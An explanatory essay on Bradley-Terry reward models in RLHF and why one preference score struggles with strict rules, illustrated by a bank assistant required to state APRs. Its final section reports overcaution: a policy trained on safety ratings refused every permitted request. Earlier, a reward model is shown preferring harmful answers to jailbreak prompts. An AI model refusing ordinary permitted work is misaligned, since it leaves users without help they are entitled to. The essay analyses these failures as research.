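# Bradley-Terry reward models, strict rules and open-ended quality: why one preference score falls short, and what has been proposed instead

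## How choices between two answers become a reward

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. That alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers train it further on the answers it gives. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer. The language model then learns to produce answers that score higher. The reward model's output is a scalar score, one number that stands for the whole quality of an answer. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy, a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt.

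*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots before it was used on language. About an hour of human comparisons was enough to teach a behaviour such as a backflip. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts, and people preferred the results to the summaries the posters had written. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions with InstructGPT. Labellers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

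In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method to several fields, including economics, philosophy and optimal control. The central formula, though, comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, and its best-known early uses were taste tests.

### Scores from paired comparisons

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley describes the problem behind it in *Paired Comparisons* (1982). Taste and smell have no natural measuring scale, and a taster who has to judge many samples at once gets tired, but can usually still say which of two samples is better. One example in the 1952 paper was roast pork from hogs fed three different diets.

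The model gives each item i a positive number π(i), its worth, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j))

Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons. The best-fitting worths for versions 1 to 4 are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Version 2 should then beat version 1 in 0.519 / (0.519 + 0.108), or 83%, of their comparisons. It actually won 112 of 140, or 80%. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4 with each other, but the worths imply that version 3 would win 62% of the time.

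This works because the model assumes that an item has the same worth whatever it is compared with. Bradley found that this assumption usually holds well in food technology and consumer testing. When it fails, one or more of the items often has a characteristic that the others lack, which may sway the judges.

Reward modelling uses the logarithm of the worth, r = log π, as the score. Substituting e^r for π and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives the form in which the Bradley-Terry model appears in nearly all work on language models:

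P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, estimating the chance that one player beats another from the difference between their ratings. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the same model for chess in 1929. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a similar model in 1927, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in practice.

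### The training loss

Four versions of a product can be compared with each other hundreds of times, but nearly every answer from a language model is new. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of competing language models. On Chatbot Arena, 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In reward modelling, a given answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is too little to estimate a separate worth for each answer. A neural network therefore computes the score from the text of the prompt x and the answer y, so what it learns from one pair carries over to other answers with similar features.

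The loss follows from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Write y_w for the answer the labeller chose and y_l for the one the labeller rejected. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that choice is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, then averages and flips the sign so that lower is better:

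loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model gives one answer 2.0 and the other 1.0. It then predicts a 73% chance that the labeller will choose the first. If the labeller does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chooses the second, which had a predicted probability of 27%, the loss is 1.31. The size of the loss's slope determines how strongly each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score above the other's, and it equals one minus the predicted probability of the labeller's choice.

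| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Predicted chance of that choice | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Surprising choices therefore move the scores a lot, and choices that the model already predicts confidently move them very little.

The Bradley-Terry model rests on assumptions about labellers that early papers left implicit and Sun and colleagues spell out. In their account, every answer has a fixed utility, which each labeller perceives with some personal bias, and the labeller picks whichever answer looks better. Across labellers, the difference between the biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution, so each answer gets a single score for all labellers. The formula also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in utility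 grows, but people still make mistakes when one answer is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, however obvious the better option.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

In practice the work has three stages, and InstructGPT is still a convenient example because Ouyang and colleagues documented it in detail.

The first stage is collecting comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which is a rough indication of how noisy the comparisons are. Other projects ask labellers to rate how much better one answer is on a five- or eight-point scale. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, almost everyone then reduces these ratings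 to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from a language model that had already learned from human demonstrations. They removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into predictions of the next word, and had the network output a single number. They trained it with the loss above, keeping all the pairs from one prompt together because shuffling pairs from different prompts into one pool made the model overfit. To test how well such models generalise to new labellers, they split the labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. These models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out of training, compared with 72.4% of those made by the labellers in the training data.

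In the last stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy. The quantity to maximise is the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

From here on, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x (not a worth, as in Bradley's notation), and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the model that the policy started from. The penalty is called a KL penalty because the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the starting model receives a penalty of 2.3β. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to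 those the reward model was trained on.

Papers often use one of two algorithms for this stage, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) or GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Both raise the probability of answers that receive a higher reward than expected and lower the probability of the rest. The difference between the actual and expected reward is called the advantage. In its usual form for language models, PPO gets the expected reward from a separate network, called the value function or critic, which learns to predict it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) also introduced a clipping rule to keep each update from being too large. Once an update has changed an action's probability by more than a set fraction in the direction that improves the training objective, changing it further brings no extra improvement.

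*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO, a variant of PPO that needs less memory because it drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60.

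### Rules, graded qualities and a bank's assistant

A bank might want an assistant for its customers. The assistant must state the annual percentage rate (APR, the yearly cost of a loan as a percentage) in every answer about loans and never promise that the bank will approve an application. Within those rules, it should be as helpful as possible.

The first two requirements are rules, which an answer either follows or breaks. Helpfulness is a matter of degree, since an explanation of repayment terms can always be a little clearer. A customer might reasonably accept a little less clarity for more detail, but the bank will not accept a missing APR in return for a friendlier tone.

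The two rules also differ from each other. The first requires something, but only when the question is about loans, and a short program could come close to checking it by looking for a percentage with the right label. The second forbids something in every answer, and applying it takes some judgment. "You're approved" plainly breaks it, but "with your income you should have no trouble" is less clear, so a person, or a language model acting as a grader, has to read the sentence and decide. The verdict is still yes or no, even if it takes some work to decide where the boundary is.

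Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rate the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7 and to answer yes-or-no questions on eleven points, such as whether an answer satisfied a constraint in the instruction (a limit of two paragraphs, for instance) or gave harmful advice. They used these verdicts to evaluate the models, but trained the reward model only on the labellers' rankings of answers.

In *Lecture 8*, Lambert makes a related distinction between tasks with a notion of correctness, such as a mathematics problem or a software test, and tasks such as writing a poem, where developers use preferences because no right answer exists. An answer about a car loan has elements of both.

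### A score without a zero

Add the same constant c to the scores of both answers in a comparison, and the loss does not change:

σ((r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The additive constant can differ for every prompt, because both answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt. Similarly, in Bradley and Terry's 1952 model, multiplying all the worths by the same number leaves every probability unchanged, so they fixed the scale by making the worths add up to 1. For reward models, Sun and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons the estimate converges on the true reward, but only up to an additive constant.

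Developers choose the zero point of the reward scale by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero, noting that the "position of the rewards is underdetermined" by the learning problem. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. A score of zero then means that an answer is about as good as a typical demonstration, but not necessarily acceptable. The same shift applies to every score in the dataset, so it doesn't change the differences between prompts.

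Training the policy does not set a zero point for the reward either. In GRPO, a constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels exactly, so rewards of 101, 102, 103 and 106 give the same four advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6. *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) describes this kind of relative reward as a natural match for reward models, which also learn from comparisons between answers to one question. PPO's critic learns to predict the constant as part of the reward, so it cancels there too, apart from estimation error. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Adding a constant to the reward multiplies all of these weights equally, so it changes neither the probabilities nor the ranking of answers to one prompt.

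Asking labellers to compare answers to different prompts could fix the constants relative to each other, and Sun and colleagues argue that such comparisons have other advantages. One constant common to all prompts would still be undetermined.

For the bank, this means that no score marks where an answer becomes compliant. Suppose a customer asks what it would cost to borrow $10,000 for a car. One answer states the APR and scores 4.0, another omits it and scores 2.5, and the model predicts that 82% of choices will go to the first. Scores of −3.0 and −4.5 would fit those choices equally well. For a second question, about a home loan, both sampled answers omit the APR. The labeller picks the clearer one, and the reward model scores it 6.0 and the other 5.0. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so it may well learn to give lower scores in general to answers without an APR, but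 both comparisons are consistent with these scores. A pass mark of 4.5 would accept both home-loan answers, which break the rule, and reject the car-loan answer that follows it.

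## Why one preference score handles strict rules badly

Comparisons don't guarantee that, for each question, every answer that follows the bank's rules scores higher than every answer that breaks them. If they did, the missing pass mark would do little harm, because training could push the policy toward the highest-scoring answers. Even when the order is right, a trained policy can still break the rules some of the time.

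### A label gives no reason

Suppose a customer asks about a car loan. The first answer states the APR and explains the repayment schedule, and the second does neither. The labeller picks the first, and the dataset records the choice but not the reason.

Suppose the reward model gives a points for an APR and b points for a schedule. If one answer has both and the other has neither, their scores differ by a + b. If every pair in the data is like this, the loss depends only on that sum, so a = 3 and b = 0 fit exactly as well as a = 0 and b = 3. With the second set of values, the model has learned nothing about the rule requiring an APR, and it will give 3 points to an answer that explains the schedule but omits the APR. Only pairs in which the two features don't appear together can correct this.

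Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe the same problem in more general terms. They treat an ideal score as a weighted sum of qualities, with weights that depend on the comparison. For a factual question, accuracy should count far more than politeness. A label doesn't show which qualities decided the choice or how much each one counted, so the model relies on patterns across the whole dataset. If most of the preferred answers are detailed, the model rewards detail everywhere. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry reward models suit only qualities that matter across the whole dataset and show on the surface, such as style. A percentage is easy to see, but the APR rule applies only to questions about loans, so it doesn't fit that description.

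They also measured how often a model makes the correct choice for a bad reason. They used generative reward models, which critique both answers before choosing one, and compared the critiques with human ones. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller open model. Such mismatches were very rare on mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely. The test may be a little harsh, since it counts a critique as flawed when it has too little in common with the human one, and an answer can be better for several reasons. Still, with only two options, a correct choice is weak evidence that the model applied the right criterion.

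### Helpfulness can pay for a violation

Even if the reward model works out that the APR matters, it also has to learn how much. Consider three answers about the car loan:

- A states the APR and explains the loan well.
- B states the APR and explains the loan badly.
- C explains the loan as well as A but omits the APR.

Labellers prefer A to B 95% of the time, because A is more helpful, and prefer A to C 95% of the time, because A follows the rule. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each preference implies a score gap of ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94. B and C therefore have the same score, and the reward model predicts that labellers would split evenly between them, although the bank would accept B and never accept C. Any improvement to C's explanation puts C ahead of B. If labellers prefer a clearer version of C to the original 75% of the time, the model predicts that they will also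 prefer it to B 75% of the time.

The tie arises because nobody compared B with C, so the model had to infer the result from the other two comparisons. If labellers also compared B with C directly and chose B 95% of the time, and the data held equal numbers of all three pairs, the best-fitting scores would put A 2.31 above B and B 2.31 above C. The model would then rank B above C correctly, though it would predict that B wins 91% of the time instead of 95%.

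So a dataset needs many pairs in which a poor answer follows the rule and a good one breaks it, and labellers must decide those pairs by the rule. Otherwise the rule's weight depends on how consistently labellers applied it in easy cases. If they slip or disagree 5% of the time, the score gap is 2.94, whether a breach would lead to a complaint or to the bank losing its licence.

### Violations that labellers miss

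Labellers who overlook a breach can reverse the order. Suppose C is now more helpful than a compliant answer, and only 40% of labellers notice that it lacks the APR. Those 40% choose the compliant answer and the rest choose C, so C scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the order.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. The paper models a choice as

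log odds of choosing an answer = default + attention × true difference

The default covers influences such as layout or order, which affect the choice whether or not the labeller reads carefully. If the true difference is 3 and attention is 0.1, the log odds are 0.3 and labellers choose the better answer 57% of the time. A true difference of 0.3 with full attention gives the same 57%. A Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of 0.3 in both cases, and the labels alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

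Collecting more data is an inefficient remedy. Xing proves that, at least when attention is low, the number of labels needed to establish which answer is better grows with the inverse square of attention. A tenth of the attention therefore requires roughly a hundred times as many labels. Even that assumes inattentive labellers don't favour the worse answer by default. In the bank's example, everyone who misses the breach prefers the more helpful answer, so no number of labels would put the compliant answer ahead.

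Some of the missing information might be recoverable from response times. In an older experiment that Xing reanalyses, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold between people. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, whereas a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference. Judging bars is very different from judging loan advice, but annotation platforms usually record response times already.

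### Reward learning as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include whether a labeller noticed the APR, who the labeller was, and which criterion they had in mind. The reward model has to combine all these cases into one score, and the paper proves that it does so by a voting rule called the Borda count.

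Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the rule in the eighteenth century. In an election with three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third, so a candidate's points from each voter equal the number of rivals that voter ranks below them. An answer's equivalent score is the average share of comparisons it would win against the others. According to the theorem, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers in exactly the order of these scores.

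An example from Xing, adapted here to the bank, shows what can go wrong. Suppose A states the APR, B omits it, and C matches B but also gets the monthly payment wrong. B and C differ in one number, so labellers usually spot the error. A is worded quite differently, so comparing it with B or C is harder.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
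| A: states the APR | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: omits the APR | 40% | – | 88% | 64% |
| C: omits the APR, wrong payment | 40% | 12% | – | 26% |

The majority is right about every pair, and A beats both B and C. The Bradley-Terry fit still gives B the highest score, because B beats C by such a wide margin. Without C, the fit would favor A over B by 60% to 40%.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, using an identity they trace back to Zermelo. At the best fit, changing one answer's score slightly cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative with respect to that score is zero. This means that each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its average observed win rate. A higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as the observed averages.

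The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any answer any score. Neither holds in practice, so real reward models tend to follow the Borda count but may not match it exactly. The dependence on other answers still matters in practice. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, which can shift the scores without adding a real alternative. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when no set of scores fits the data exactly, training finds the closest fit, weighted by how often each pair appears. Whether a violation outranks a compliant answer can therefore depend on which pairs the developer chose to collect.

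Developers often take a majority vote on each pair before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. The Copeland rule would correctly put A first in the table above. But when 60% of labellers miss a breach, the majority vote turns a narrow win for the answer that breaks the rule into a unanimous one.

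Votes also don't show how much a choice matters to each voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for poorer students. The information is very useful to low-income users, but they are outvoted, so the assistant learns to leave it out. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit of each option from comparisons alone. Bradley-Terry learning ranks options by average benefit when the disagreement follows the same distribution for every option. A rule that some labellers notice and others miss breaks this condition, because it adds disagreement only to the answers that violate it.

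They then tested the effect on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which labellers judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Each test pair had a safe answer and a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt, which is written to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
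| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model recovered most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but it preferred the harmful answer about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer. When they judged answers by the low end of that range, so that disagreement counted against an answer, the better of two versions preferred the harmful answer much less often than the combined model, though still 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%.

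### A finite gap leaves some violations

Now suppose that the scores are in the right order, and every compliant answer scores 2.94 more than every violation. Since the optimal policy weights each answer by π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), dividing the total weight of compliant answers by that of violations gives

odds of complying after training = odds before training × e^(gap/β)

If the starting model complies half the time and β = 1, the odds become 19 to 1, so 5% of answers still break the rule. That is also the share of comparisons in which labellers preferred the violation. With even starting odds and β = 1, the optimal policy reproduces the labellers' inconsistency exactly. Other starting points and penalties give very different results:

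| Violations before training | After, β = 2 | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 19% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 67% | 32% | 2.4% |

Lowering β magnifies every difference in score, including the mistaken ones. The missed violation scored 0.41 above the compliant answer. If the policy started out equally likely to give either answer, it would break the rule 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. The tie between the badly explained compliant answer and the well-explained violation stays a tie at any β. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds that, in the limit as the KL restriction relaxes, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest Borda count. This helps the bank only if that answer follows the rules.

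The alternative is to widen the reward gap between compliant and violating answers. If the two start out equally likely and β = 1, reducing violations to one in a million takes a gap of 13.8. For a plain Bradley-Terry model to learn that gap, labellers would have to prefer the compliant answer in all but one in a million comparisons, which no group of people will manage.

Their mistakes could also include random choices, which the plain model leaves out. If labellers choose at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues allowed for, even one who otherwise always applies the rule would pick the violation 5% of the time. A 95% preference would then put no upper limit on the gap. Developers can also construct the pairs themselves. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the chosen answers come from one generator and the rejected answers independently from another, the Bradley-Terry model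 fits exactly, and an answer's score is the log of how much more likely the first generator is to produce it. Suppose 99% of the first generator's answers state the APR, 1% of the second's do, and the two are otherwise alike. The gap is then 2 ln 99, or 9.2. At β = 1 and even starting odds, about one answer in 9,800 would still violate the rule.

### Preferences that form a cycle

All of the above assumes that some set of scores could at least put the answers in the labellers' order. Sometimes none can. Suppose the bank's labellers see these three answers:

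- A displays the APR prominently but says little else.
- B puts the APR in a footnote and gives more detail.
- C omits the APR and gives the most detail.

Most labellers prefer B to A because both comply and B is more detailed. When comparing B with C, many overlook the APR in B's footnote and choose C for its detail. When comparing A with C, most prefer A, because its prominent APR makes the omission in C obvious. So B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, attributes such cycles to different features deciding different comparisons.

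No scores can reproduce these choices, since A would have to score above C, C above B, and B above A. According to Xing, scores can reproduce a set of win rates if and only if the log odds around every cycle add up to zero. If each majority here is 70%, each log odds is 0.85 and the total is 2.54. If labellers compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and so loses the labellers' clear preference for A over C.

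Ten answers form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own win rate, but the model derives all 45 rates from ten scores, which have only nine independent differences. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) presents this as a trade of flexibility for simplicity, which also lets the model learn from few comparisons.

In about 15,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models, Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in log odds was cyclic, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The effect weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side, and the votes compare whole models across many prompts, not answers to one question. This suggests that cycles are real but small on average, and they probably matter less to the bank than missed violations do. Methods such as Nash learning avoid the problem of cycles by comparing answers without a score.

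### What a single number can do

A single number may still be able to represent a strict rule. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, not estimate accurate probabilities. They call this order consistency, which means that a truly better answer must always get a higher learned score. The learned score can then be any increasing function of the true score. If a system samples 16 answers and returns the one with the highest score, every such function selects the same answer. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model is a harder task than necessary, and Sun and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer won or lost its comparison.

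A suitable score for the bank is easy to write down. Let helpfulness lie between 0 and 1, and let "complies" be 1 if the answer follows the rule and 0 if it does not:

score = M · complies + helpfulness, with M greater than 1

With M = 2, violations score between 0 and 1 and compliant answers between 2 and 3, so even the most helpful violation scores below the least helpful compliant answer. Helpfulness decides the order within each group. The same method works for several rules. Weights of 8, 4 and 2 would rank three rules in strict order of priority, with helpfulness last, because each weight exceeds the total of everything below it.

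*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses a reward of this form to train search agents, which look up information before answering. It scores the answer between 0 and 1, then adds a bonus of at most 0.25 for finding useful documents. A fully correct answer therefore always outranks a completely wrong one, however good the search was. A partly correct answer can still lose to a worse one, since an answer that scores 0.5 with the full bonus gets 0.75 and beats one that scores 0.7 with no bonus. This can't happen with the bank's rule, because an answer either follows it or breaks it.

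An order like the bank's is called lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. A well-known result in economics is that no numerical score can represent a lexicographic order when both criteria are continuous. Suppose the first criterion can take any value between 0 and 1. Each value would need its own interval of scores, to leave room for differences on the second criterion, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values but only countably many fractions. If the first criterion is a yes-or-no rule, only two intervals are needed, so a single score can represent the order.

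One score again can't put the rule strictly first when the policy chooses between risks instead of finished answers, because the probability of a violation is continuous. Suppose one way of answering always complies and has a helpfulness of 0.5, while another has a helpfulness of 0.9 but breaks the rule with probability p. If complying adds M to the score, their expected scores are M + 0.5 and M(1 − p) + 0.9, so the second is higher whenever p is below 0.4/M. That threshold is 20% when M = 2 and 0.4% when M = 100, and no finite M brings it to zero. Such risks are common, since a grader might or might not read a borderline promise of approval as a violation.

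Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy also depends on the size of the gap between scores, as it did for the learned scores. Suppose M = 2, a compliant answer has a helpfulness of 0.5, and a violating answer has 0.9. The compliant answer scores 1.6 higher, but if the reference policy is equally likely to give either answer and β = 1, the optimal policy still breaks the rule 17% of the time.

Training speed also depends on the gaps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce. Experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this, and less accurate reward models sometimes trained better policies. For the bank's rule, the variance in reward from compliance is M² · q(1 − q), where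 q is the probability that the policy complies. This is 0.25 M² at q = 0.5 but only about 0.001 M² at q = 0.001, so a policy that almost never states the APR gets very little signal that it should, even from a flawless score.

Raising M has a limited effect in GRPO because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of four answers comply with the rule and have helpfulness scores of 0.2 and 0.8, while the other two violate it and have scores of 0.3 and 0.9. The more helpful violation gets an advantage of −0.65 when M = 2 and −0.94 when M = 10. In an evenly split group like this one, its advantage approaches −1 as M grows but never goes below it. If all four answers comply, M cancels out and only helpfulness determines the advantages.

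### The dispute over scalar reward

The bank's problem is a small part of a broader disagreement about reinforcement learning. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their reward is a single number, which they think can represent a weighted combination of several objectives.

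Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that this leaves out too much. One of their objections is that weighted sums miss some reasonable compromises. If three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives, a weighted sum never selects the balanced one. With any weights that sum to 1, it gets 0.4 and one of the extremes gets at least 0.5. They add that a lexicographic order has no scalar form, and that a system which keeps its objectives separate can adapt quickly when priorities change. The last point applies to a bank, whose disclosure rules change with the law. The claim about lexicographic orders is too broad, since the M formula represents one when the rule is yes-or-no, but it is correct when options are compared by their risk of breaking the rule.

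Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, list the conditions that preferences must satisfy for a single reward to represent them. Two of these matter for strict rules. The first is continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. For the bank, some small risk of a missing APR must therefore be worth taking for a more helpful answer. A bank that rejects every such gamble violates continuity. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner dropped this condition in 1953 to obtain utilities with several dimensions.

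The second condition is independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses the preference between them. A limit on the average violation rate can break this condition. Say the bank tolerates violations in at most 1% of answers, so it prefers a policy with none to a more helpful policy with 2%. If half of all customers get a third policy that never violates the rule, giving the other half the more helpful policy keeps violations to 1% of answers, and the bank now prefers it. Constrained training methods directly optimize for this kind of goal.

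Continuity seems a reasonable requirement in the bank's case. A language model samples its text, so nearly every answer has some probability, and a bank that accepted no risk of a violation could not use one. The bank does have to decide how heavily to penalise violations. With the M formula it sets the penalty explicitly, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit infers it from how consistently labellers applied the rule.

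### Where each fault lies

These problems have different causes, so a change that removes one can leave the others untouched.

| Fault | Main cause | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The model may reward the wrong feature | Labels | Recorded reasons, or pairs in which the features come apart |
| Missed violations score higher | Labels | Labellers or checks that catch the breach |
| Helpfulness offsets a violation | Bradley-Terry fit | A weight for the rule that the developer sets |
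| Rankings depend on which other answers are compared | Bradley-Terry fit | Different pairs, or another way to combine votes |
| Cycles disappear | Single number | Comparing answers without a score |
| Some risk of violation is always acceptable | Single number, averaged | A separate limit on violations |
| Violations remain after training | Optimisation | A larger gap, a smaller β or a better starting model |
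| Rare compliance gives little signal | Optimisation | A starting model that already complies fairly often |

Using several scores instead of one would not fix the first two faults. A separate compliance score would still be wrong about missing APRs if it were trained on the choices of labellers who overlook them.

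## What it costs to teach a rule through comparisons

Better pairs would fix several of these faults if they covered each rule and the labellers noticed violations. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) compares OpenAI's rule-based method with a baseline trained on human ratings. The annotators knew the rules and had labelled similar conversations for several months, but the first policy trained on their ratings still refused every permitted request in the evaluation.

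### How the reward model came to favour refusals

The rules covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. In each area the model had to refuse some requests and answer others, such as a request to classify a hateful passage or summarise a news report about a crime. Most refusals had to contain a short apology and a statement that the model couldn't help, without judging the user. If someone asked about methods of self-harm, the model had to refuse more gently and acknowledge their emotional state.

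For each of about 6,700 conversations, annotators sampled four answers from a model and rated them from 1 to 7. If the request called for a refusal, a perfect refusal got a 7, a wordy one got less, and an answer with forbidden content got a 1. Annotators also supplied an ideal answer, and they resampled when the four were too alike. Mu and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons and mixed them with comparisons based only on helpfulness. The safety comparisons made up about 1% of the reward model's data.

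The policy that refused everything had a perfect safety score because a refusal contains nothing harmful. Mu and colleagues traced the constant refusals to the permitted requests, only a third of which had a low-rated refusal among their answers. They had asked annotators for diverse answers without specifying how often to include a refusal. The training set had 2,679 permitted requests and the same number that called for a firm refusal, so it contained about three times as many good examples of refusing as bad ones.

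Suppose a reward model could not distinguish permitted requests from prohibited ones. If refusals won three comparisons for every one they lost, the Bradley-Terry fit would score a refusal ln 3, or 1.10, above the alternative for every request. A real reward model can partly distinguish them, and this one gave refusals of permitted requests almost the same average score as helpful answers. A policy that always refused therefore lost very little reward on permitted requests and never risked the low score for a harmful answer.

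Just 1% of the data could have this effect because the other 99% compared answers to requests that involved nothing unsafe. Those comparisons probably contained few refusals, so the model could learn little from them about when refusing is wrong. The effect depended on the balance among the pairs that involved a refusal, however small their share of the data.

### A repair with fifty refusals

Mu and colleagues wrote a list of about 50 refusals. For every permitted request, they replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers with a refusal from the list, then trained the reward model and the policy again. The new policy no longer refused everything. In a human evaluation of the largest models, it produced no unsafe content and answered 84.7% of permitted requests. It still refused some of them, such as a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. A model trained on helpfulness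 alone answered 98.1% of permitted requests, but 6.4% of its responses were unsafe.

So the worst of the failure came from the data, and comparisons could correct it, but the error was an easy one. Nobody could overlook a model that refuses everything, and "I can't help with that" is a wrong answer to any permitted request, so 50 refusals were enough for thousands of conversations. The bank has no stock wrong answer like this. To teach its assistant not to recite an APR when a customer asks about opening hours, someone would have to produce plausible answers that make this mistake, one question at a time.

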